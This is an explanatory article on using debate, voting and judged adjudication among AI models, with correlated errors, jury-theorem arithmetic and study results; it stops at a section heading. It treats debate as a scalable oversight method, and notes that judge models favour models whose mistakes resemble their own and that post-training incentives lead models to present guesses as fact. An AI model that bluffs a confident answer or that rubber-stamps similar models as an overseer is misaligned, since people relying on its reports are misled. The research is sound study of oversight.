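# Debate and adjudication among independently trained AI models as a route to reliable outputs

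## What does it mean for separately trained models to check one another?

Debate and adjudication are ways of getting one answer from several AI models. Each model receives the same question, and the models then vote, criticise one another's answers, or argue before a judge. A rule that the designers fixed in advance turns the exchange into a single output. People use these procedures because no single model is reliable enough to trust alone on every question, and a second model may catch the first one's errors. How many errors it can catch depends largely on how differently the two models were trained.

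### Language models and their mistakes

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. During training, the program processes examples, and when its output misses the target, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the next attempt a little closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for the outputs they want. Models trained with different data and methods end up with different weights, so they may fail on different inputs.

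Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to both pre-training and post-training. Pre-training fits a model to plausible text, from which it can learn regular patterns such as spelling. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has to guess when the training data hardly mention the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could in principle teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that present guesses as fact.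 In May 2025 the researchers asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only about an 86% chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each.

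### Degrees of independence

A checker is useful only where it does not make the same mistake as the model it checks. So it matters how much the two have in common, which can range from everything to, at best, fairly little.

Asking one model several times gives the weakest kind of independence. Models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Taking the most common answer from repeated samples is called self-consistency. This filters out occasional errors, and if the model gives three different dates for one person's birthday, the disagreement at least shows that it is guessing. But more samples do not correct an error that the model makes nearly every time.

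Designers can also give copies of one model different role prompts, so that one copy plays a contract lawyer and another a sceptical accountant. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, calls such an identity a persona. A persona may specify the copy's supposed expertise, its temperament or the position it has to defend. All the personas run on the same weights, so they share any gaps in what the model learned. Of the 151 debate designs in the survey, 81.5% ran all debaters on the same underlying model and 27.8% mixed models. The figures overlap because some studies did both.

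Sibling models come from one developer. They have separate weights but may share data, methods and sometimes a whole pre-training run, as when a developer adds image-reading to an existing text model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol are siblings. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared a committee of these three with two others, one made up of three copies of Terra and a mixed one that combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Only the members of the mixed committee are independently trained in the strong sense, meaning that different developers produced them in separate training runs with different data and methods.

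Different company names are evidence that two models were trained independently, but they don't prove it. Leading developers all gather much of their training data from the internet. They may also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, sometimes one from another company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that disclosure about training data is patchy, so an outsider often cannot tell how much two models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer whose wrong answers coincided almost perfectly, although the paper identifies no public link between them.

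In one small trial, Kalai and colleagues asked models from three developers for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different false titles. Someone who saw all three would know that something was wrong, but not what the true title was. In a second small trial, models from three developers all miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", so a checker from another company would have been little help.

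### Two purposes, one word

Qian distinguishes two projects that are both called "debate." In answer generation, models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output. In oversight, a judge (a human or a model) uses competing arguments to assess an answer that it might be unable to produce or verify alone.

Debate among models can aim at a better answer or at oversight, and the two aims differ in who makes the final decision. When the aim is a better answer, the models are typically of similar strength and decide together. The fair comparison is with other uses of the same computation, such as asking one good model many times. When the aim is oversight, a judge decides, even though it is often the weakest participant. The fair comparison is with what the judge would have decided without the debate, or after hearing a single adviser. A procedure can succeed at one aim and fail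 at the other. Three strong models might converge on the right answer through arguments that no human could follow, which would not help a human oversee them. A debate might also make a weak judge much more accurate than it would be alone, but still less accurate than either debater.

The earliest work on debate between AI systems was about oversight. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems be trained to argue against each other before a human judge. Researchers now count this proposal as one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the supervision of strong systems by weaker supervisors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists it with three others and treats other work on debate among language models separately. That other work began in 2023, when Du and colleagues had several instances of a language model propose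 answers and debate them in rounds until they agreed on one. It has grown quickly. Of the studies that Motger and colleagues collected, 14 date from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although their search ended in July 2025.

### Four procedures on one question

Suppose a firm buys a pump with a guarantee that runs until 10 March 2027. The pump breaks, and the seller supplies a new one on 5 January 2026. Under the contract, a replacement is covered for twelve months or for the rest of the original guarantee, whichever is longer. Three models from different developers are asked when the new pump's cover ends. The right answer is 10 March 2027, because fourteen months of the original guarantee were left. Model A gives that date, but models B and C add twelve months to the delivery date and answer 5 January 2027.

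In a plain vote, the process ends there. Each model has seen only the question, a short program counts the answers, and the wrong date wins two to one. The counting rule alone determines the result, so it must also specify what happens in a tie, whether two differently worded answers count as the same, and whether a more confident model gets more weight. If the answers are numbers, the program can average them instead. A panel can judge someone else's answer in the same way. Each member gives a verdict on it, right or wrong, good or bad, and a vote or an average combines the verdicts.

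Peer debate opens with the same three separate answers, and then each model reads what the others wrote and answers again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, put the usual form into symbols. Write x for the question and πᵢ for model i. The model's opening answer, yᵢ,₀, depends on x alone. In every later round t its answer is

yᵢ,ₜ = πᵢ(x; Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ stands for the answers its peers gave in the round before and yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ for its own previous answer, which some designs leave out. After a set number of rounds a majority vote over the latest answers gives the result. With the pump, model B might read A's remark that fourteen months were left, redo the sum and switch, so that the right date wins by two to one. But A is reading too, and what A reads is two models in agreement against it. If A gives way, the final answer is wrong and unanimous. The decision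 still falls to the count, only now the votes have influenced one another.

Designs differ in what each model reads and when. In nearly half of the designs surveyed by Motger and colleagues, the models write at the same time from the same material. In most of the others they take turns, so an early speaker can sway the later ones. Nearly three quarters of the designs let every model read every other model's output, while some restrict each model to a neighbour or a small group. Some designs stop when all the models agree, up to a maximum number of rounds, instead of running for a fixed number. In Qian's committees, a member reads the opening answers and the replies so far, but never sees its opponent's current answer option or the opponent's private rating of how far it agrees.

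Names matter as well. A model that can tell its own earlier answer from a peer's may cling to its own, or it may give in to the peer whatever the arguments. Choi and colleagues measure both tendencies on the cases where two models disagreed in the previous round. Conformity is the share of those cases in which a model takes over its peer's answer, and obstinacy the share in which it repeats its own. Their remedy is to strip the labels from the exchange, so that a model reads a set of answers without being told which is whose. (It might still recognise its own phrasing, of course.)

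In judged debate, models A and B are opponents and C is the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the organisers assign each debater one of two answers to defend. In each round, both debaters write their arguments at the same time. They can see the transcript of the earlier rounds but not what their opponent is writing. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the whole transcript and picks an answer. Here, A argues for March and B for January. In round one, A points to the fourteen months that were left, and B to the twelve-month rule. In round two, A can reply that the contract grants the longer of the two periods, and B has to respond. C then chooses. B has to argue for January even if its own calculation now gives March, because what the debaters would have answered on their own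 no longer counts. If both assigned dates were wrong, C could not pick a correct answer.

The debaters can also take turns, as Irving and colleagues proposed, with each statement replying to the one before. Replies then come faster and stay closer to the point, but no one answers the last speaker. Simultaneous rounds avoid this asymmetry, but an argument made in round one is not rebutted until round two.

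The designers of a debate must also choose what the judge may see. If C has the contract, it can check the clause itself, and the debate only directs its attention. If only A and B have it, C depends on what they quote. Khan and colleagues used the second arrangement. The debaters had a science-fiction story of several thousand words, the judge did not, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and the debaters could write private notes that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. Because model judges tend to favour a debater for its place on the page, the researchers had each debate judged twice, with the order swapped the second time. For the main measurements, both debaters were copies of one model; a separate tournament set different models against each other.

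Several variants are common. In interactive debate, the judge may ask the debaters questions or comment after each round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines debate with more than one judge. In another variant, one model defends a single answer and a second model, the critic, looks for faults in it. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer with no opponent while the judge questions it. In Khan and colleagues' test, the consultant's answer was right half the time. The consultant had 300 words per argument and each debater had 150, so the judge had about the same amount to read either way. Consultancy serves as the comparison for judged debate because a judge also learns something from one well-informed adviser, so only the difference between the two can be credited to having an opponent.

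The last of the four procedures is a panel that uses a chair instead of a count to produce the final answer. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, used it on invented eye-clinic cases with panels of four models. One panel had models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In their procedure, every member first answers alone. A program then replaces the members' names with letters, and every member reviews all the answers, including its own, and ranks them from best to worst. Finally, the chair receives the case, the anonymised answers and all the reviews, and writes the panel's answer.

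Suppose model C chairs the panel on the pump. It reads two answers for January and one for March, along with three reviews, at least one of which may mention the longer period. It doesn't have to follow the rankings, so it can go with the majority, side with A, or write an answer that no member proposed. Because one model makes the final decision, its blind spots can strongly affect the result. In Misaghi and colleagues' panels, the chair was also the member ranked highest on a public leaderboard, so its own answer was among the anonymous ones it had to judge.

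The design goes back to a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Language Log's *LLM Council* reproduces his description of it. Commercial products have since adopted related ideas. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes two features of the company's research assistant. In "Critique", one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. The models used include some from Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no debate, because the first model does not respond to the review. In "Council", an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ, leaving the final decision to the reader. Models can also work together earlier, while searching for a solution, by extending one another's partial attempts.

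### Players, payoffs, equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, offers a way to predict how such exchanges will go. The players are the models and sometimes the judge. Each player chooses a strategy, such as arguing honestly, bluffing or copying a peer, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff, a number that the player tries to maximize. For a language model, the payoff is most real during training, when rewards shape the weights. A prompt that tells a trained model to win, or to be accurate, sets a payoff only to the extent that the model follows it.

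Judged debate is a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge's verdict determines the scores, so the truth affects them only by affecting the verdict. In peer debate, the models usually share an aim, so they can all gain or all lose together.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and it need not be a good outcome. Suppose models B and C each earn a point whenever their final answers match. If both say January, a model that switches to March on its own loses its point. Both saying March would be just as stable. If each model instead earns a point for the correct date, whatever the other says, then giving the date it thinks most likely to be correct is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other players do. But whoever awards the points must already know the correct date, and finding that date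 was the reason for asking several models.

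## How independent are the errors of models from different developers?

Models from different developers get the same questions wrong much more often than they would if their errors were independent, but not so often that voting is useless. This matters because nobody can reward a panel of models for an answer that nobody knows yet, so the panel's accuracy has to come from its members making mistakes on different questions. When they do, the right answer tends to win the vote. In the pump example, two of the three models made the same mistake, and the vote failed.

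### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a jury's size affects its accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each juror has the same probability p of being right, and one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If p is above one half, a majority vote of three jurors is right more often than a single juror, a vote of five is right more often still, and accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the effect reverses and a large jury is almost sure to be wrong.

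If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore correct 89.6% of the time. With nine such voters, it would be correct 98.0% of the time.

Suppose now that the three voters' errors are correlated. With probability 0.44 all three take their answer from a single draw, so they are right or wrong together, and with probability 0.56 they vote independently as before. The majority is then right with probability 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.896, or about 85.4%. Even with an unlimited number of voters, that probability would rise only to 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 1, or 91.2%.

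Error correlation, ρ, puts a number on this. Write 1 for each question that a model gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right; ρ is the ordinary correlation between two models' columns of ones and zeros. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the example it is 0.44. If K voters share an error rate ε and every pair has the same correlation, the share of the panel that is wrong varies from question to question with variance

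(1/K) ε(1−ε) [1 + (K−1)ρ]

With ρ at zero the bracket equals 1, and the variance shrinks towards nothing as K grows. With ρ above zero it never falls below ρε(1−ε). The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

K / (1 + (K−1)ρ)

If nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes, then 9 / (1 + 8ρ) = 2, so the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.3 independent votes.

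The formula describes variance, not accuracy. Panels with the same average ρ can differ in how often the majority is right, depending on whether errors cluster in pairs of models or across the whole panel. Also, ρ rises whenever some questions are harder than others for all the models, so an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key raises it just as a shared flaw in training would.

### An engineering precedent

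Software engineers used majority voting among programs long before anyone used it among language models. In N-version programming, separate people write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption.

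Students at two universities, told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two cases eight versions failed at once. The common faults appeared in versions from both universities. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0.

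Voting still improved reliability. In the published failure counts, an average version failed on about 700 cases in a million, while two or more members of an average trio failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that second figure would have been near one. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the trio's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty, although the trio still failed only about one-nineteenth as often as a single version. Knight and Leveson wrote only that reliability might fall short of the theory. Their experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work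 by Hatton also found that several versions can bring useful gains without being independent.

### What the measurements show

The broadest survey for language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on HuggingFace, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Both collections include related models as well as models from different developers. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Some of the excess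 comes from the questions themselves, because many contain one tempting wrong option that would attract people too.

The same study used a regression to separate the effects of developer, architecture (the design of the network) and accuracy. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average added more than 13. Two accurate models from different companies therefore agreed more often than two average models from the same company. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and higher accuracy in both models 5.

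Accurate models agree a great deal simply because both are right, and a fair measure of similarity has to take that out. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of two-option questions. Independent errors would make them agree on 82% of the questions, 81% with both right and 1% with both wrong. If they in fact agree on 91%, they have covered half the distance from 82% to 100%, and κ is 0.5. The full version of the measure, called CAPA, works with the probabilities that each model gives to the options, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

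Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. To test how this similarity affects oversight, the researchers had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after a correction for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. In a second experiment, strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved most when the two had initially made different mistakes.

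*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured the value of a panel, using nine models from seven developers, including two from OpenAI and two from Meta. It used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, asked which of two responses was better and had fixed answers. To estimate what independent voting would have achieved, Kohli simulated panels in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors on easier and harder items but voted independently of the others.

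| Dataset | Average ρ | Effective votes | Nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.98% expected from nine independent votes. Five judges were enough to provide 90% of the panel's information. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly less independent, raising ρ to 0.456.

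Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and a model that sides with 40 people against 60 has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Debatable items can't fully explain the correlation, though, because it was highest on RewardBench, where the answers were fixed. Even on the MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

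Newer models show a similar pattern on a legal test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Yet at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

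The vote was more accurate than the average of its fifteen members, about 0.75, but less accurate than the best member, partly because the panel included models that scored below 0.6. Still, fifteen independent voters with an accuracy of 0.75 would have a correct majority about 98% of the time, well above 0.843. The five questions that every model failed (a co-failure rate, β, of 1.6%) are weaker evidence of the effects of common training than one might expect. One required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine, and in the other two the correct option was "both" or "none".

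### What a different developer buys

If errors overlap this much, does it still pay to take the second model from another company? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer a useful way to think about it. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

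If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.44, both will be wrong on about 11% of questions, with 4% from chance overlap and about 7% from correlation. Using a checker that differs more from the first model lowers ρ and so reduces the part from correlation, while a more accurate checker reduces both parts at the same ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families using probes, small classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its text. Pairing models across families cut the average ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the reason is that some models from other families were less accurate, and their additional errors offset the benefit of variety.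 Among families with equally accurate models, mixing lowered the share by at most about one percentage point.

In Kohli's panel, sharing a developer also had only a weak effect. On MNLI, the two same-developer pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The gap between same-developer and different-developer pairs was wider on RewardBench, at 0.11, so a model from another developer is still probably the better choice when the candidates are equally good, though the improvement is not large.

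Combining closely related models can add almost nothing to accuracy. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested every possible jury of three drawn from its five best small judges, which graded answers with access to the solution. The juries added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, those five judges came from two families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so each jury contained at least two models from the same family.

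### Why the errors coincide

Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, since a mistake that is common on the internet can enter every model, but the surveys do not test this. A proper test would train models that differ only in their data and compare their errors. Even a rough version is not possible with commercial models, because developers disclose only some details of their training data.

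Distillation would copy errors directly from one model to another. It might explain the near-identical wrong answers of the Google and Writer models, but that one pair cannot explain a pattern across hundreds of pairs. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer, partly to keep distillation from distorting the result, and similarity still rose with accuracy. Their design does not rule out distillation between companies.

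There is slightly more evidence on post-training. Goel and colleagues found that the rise in similarity was steeper among models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. This is consistent with similar post-training making models more alike, though tuned models may also differ from untuned ones in other ways. The HuggingFace regression suggests that architecture matters within a family, but a preliminary comparison by Goel and colleagues indicates that switching to Mamba, a quite different architecture, may not be enough to make errors diverge. They do not describe any of these links as causal. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

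Difficulty may explain more of the overlap in errors than the papers suggest. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and in Kohli's MNLI data difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall from independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and language models may find different questions hard. Knight and Leveson's programmers shared no training run, yet they still forgot the same angle. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that testing removes unusual errors first and leaves the common ones. If that carries over to language models, it would help explain why better models have more similar errors, and switching to a model from another developer would not remove the overlap.

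### Correcting the count

Another response is to accept the correlation and adjust for it when counting votes. Suppose five judges are equally accurate, but three nearly always vote alike while the other two vote independently. If the three vote "correct" and the other two vote "wrong", a simple majority gives "correct". A method that adjusts for the correlation counts the three as little more than one vote, so "wrong" can win.

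It is hard to tell which judges depend on one another without an answer key. The Dawid–Skene method of 1979 estimates the true answers from the judges' votes, scores each judge against those estimates, reweights the votes, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. A group of judges that make the same errors can therefore look reliable, because their votes helped produce the estimates they are scored against.

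Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. Their approach adapts a physicist's model of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Write vᵢ for judge i's vote, +1 or −1. The evidence for "correct", as log-odds, then takes the form

b + Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

The weights aᵢ reflect how much to trust each judge, and the terms cᵢⱼ adjust for pairs of judges whose verdicts are correlated. If these correlations are the same whether the true answer is "correct" or "wrong", the expression reduces to a weighted vote with corrected weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that methods that ignore dependence can choose the wrong label even when their estimate of each judge's accuracy is correct, and that adding judges does not fix this when the judges share hidden influences.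 Their method outperformed the classical ones on three real datasets.

*CARE*, a 2026 paper on confounder-aware aggregation, models each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality and influences that affect several judges at once, such as a bias toward long answers, and separates the two without labels. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced the error of the combined score by up to 26.8%, which would lower an error rate of 20% to just under 15%.

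Kohli's results are less encouraging. The older methods, including one that used the correct answers to weight judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the simulated independent one. A scheme that explicitly used the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Kohli's percentages are shares of the gap to an ideal panel and the other paper's are shares of the error. Reweighting helps somewhat when some judges depend on each other more than others do, but it can't correct a mistake they all share, because there is no dissenting vote to give more weight to.

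Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this limit. Without labels, two models that agree on a truth can look exactly like two that agree on a falsehood. Their partial remedy is to ask models about opposite statements. A model that accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 must be wrong once, and if two models both do so, they must share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what typical pairs of models jointly accepted was false, and this check could certify only 2% to 11%. It misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject its opposite. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead checks agreements that look risky against sources.

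### When a good panel disagrees

Disagreement within a panel is often a better sign than unanimity. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how an ideal panel of independent, competent advisers would look to a user who sees only the votes. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. Independent advisers who are imperfect will disagree, and they will do so more often as the panel grows.

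When advisers are less than 80% accurate, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with a panel of 14 if each adviser is right 70% of the time, and with a panel of six if each is right 60% of the time. The two events overlap, so a divided panel can still be right, but a narrow majority is less likely to be. With 14 advisers at 70%, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

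Too little disagreement can be a sign of dependence. Nine independent judges who were each right 68% of the time would be unanimous on about 3% of items. Kohli's nine judges, which had about that accuracy on MNLI, were unanimous on 32%. Part of the difference comes from easy items that all the judges get right, and Sasahara and colleagues advise allowing for difficulty and unequal skill before treating low disagreement as a warning. Their calculation also assumes that the advisers answer separately. Models that read one another's answers may come to agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

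## Does arguing improve on taking a vote?

Letting models argue before they vote usually adds little accuracy over a vote on their separate answers. The clearest exceptions are in mathematics, where a reader can check an argument step by step. Early studies made debate look more effective, largely because they compared it with one quick answer from a single model. A debate produces several answers and ends in a count, which can raise accuracy even without any argument. The effect of arguing therefore has to be measured against a vote among models that never read one another's work.

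### The first results

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Du, Li and colleagues tested the form of peer debate that many later designs build on. The debaters were copies of one model, and a majority vote settled any disagreement left after the last round. Most tests used three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, debating for two rounds.

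The researchers compared debate with one copy answering alone, one copy reviewing its own answer, and a majority vote. On sums involving six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a vote 75.0% and a debate 81.8%. On school word problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate also led to better chess moves than the vote did, as rated by the chess program Stockfish. On the two mathematical tasks, roughly half of debate's improvement over a single copy came from having several answers to count, and the other half from the exchange. The benefit of the exchange is less certain on the word problems, where the margins of error were about as large as the four-point difference between the vote and the debate. A debate also takes at least twice as many calls to the model as a vote among the same number of copies, and those extra calls could instead have gone to a larger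 vote.

Some of the debates reached a correct answer that none of the copies had given at first, which a vote could not have done. Asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, the three copies first answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's answers, all three gave the correct answer, 160.

Du and colleagues also noticed that the copies tended to agree readily, and suggested that post-training might be the cause. Changing the prompt made a copy trust its own answer more or less, which changed how long the debates lasted. Readiness to agree can spread errors as well as correct them, depending on whether the peer is right.

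### Stronger comparisons

In tests mainly on medical questions, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) found that debate among copies of one model did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers. Debate was also sensitive to its settings, and some designs improved a good deal when the researchers adjusted how strongly the prompts urged the debaters to agree.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader re-test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. It covered five debate designs, including the one by Du and colleagues, on nine standard tests with four models. In the main comparison, all the debaters in a run were copies of the same model, and each design made about six calls per question. The baselines included chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a single model to reason step by step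 before it answers, and self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several such attempts. Each debate design did significantly better than chain-of-thought in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and test.

The scores below, in percent, are for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last column gives the best score among the five debate designs.

| Test | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | Design by Du and colleagues | Best debate design |
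|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 80.4 |
| AGIEval (school and professional exams) | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.7 | 78.1 | – | 68.1 | 85.6 |

The first two columns explain much of the earlier enthusiasm. With this model, debate beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the older studies. But telling one copy to reason step by step usually worked better than debate, with one call instead of six. Self-consistency was the most accurate method on five of the seven tests where the researchers could use it. They could not use it for programming, presumably because programs that do the same job rarely match word for word, so there is no most common answer.

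The paper describes the design by Du and colleagues as scoring below chain-of-thought on all nine tests with GPT-4o mini, but its published scores put that design ahead on both mathematics tests and level on a third test.

Results with a newer model are mixed as well. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) prompted three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to act as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and to decide as a panel whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Each copy gave a verdict alone, read the others' arguments, and gave a second verdict. Depending on the dataset, the panel scored from 8.5 percentage points above a single GPT-5 mini to 4.4 points below it. Those differences do not measure the effect of debate, because the panel used a different model from the one it was compared with. On the dataset with the 8.5-point gain, the panel scored 1.3 points below a single reasoning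 model.

Ji's analysis of what the copies wrote is more informative. A typical second-round argument was very close in meaning to the material from round one, according to a similarity measure. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel recognised 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single model, while performance on unsupported claims hardly changed. Ji reads this as a shift towards leniency. Such a shift helps if the single model was too strict and hurts if it was already too lenient.

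### Why an exchange may add nothing

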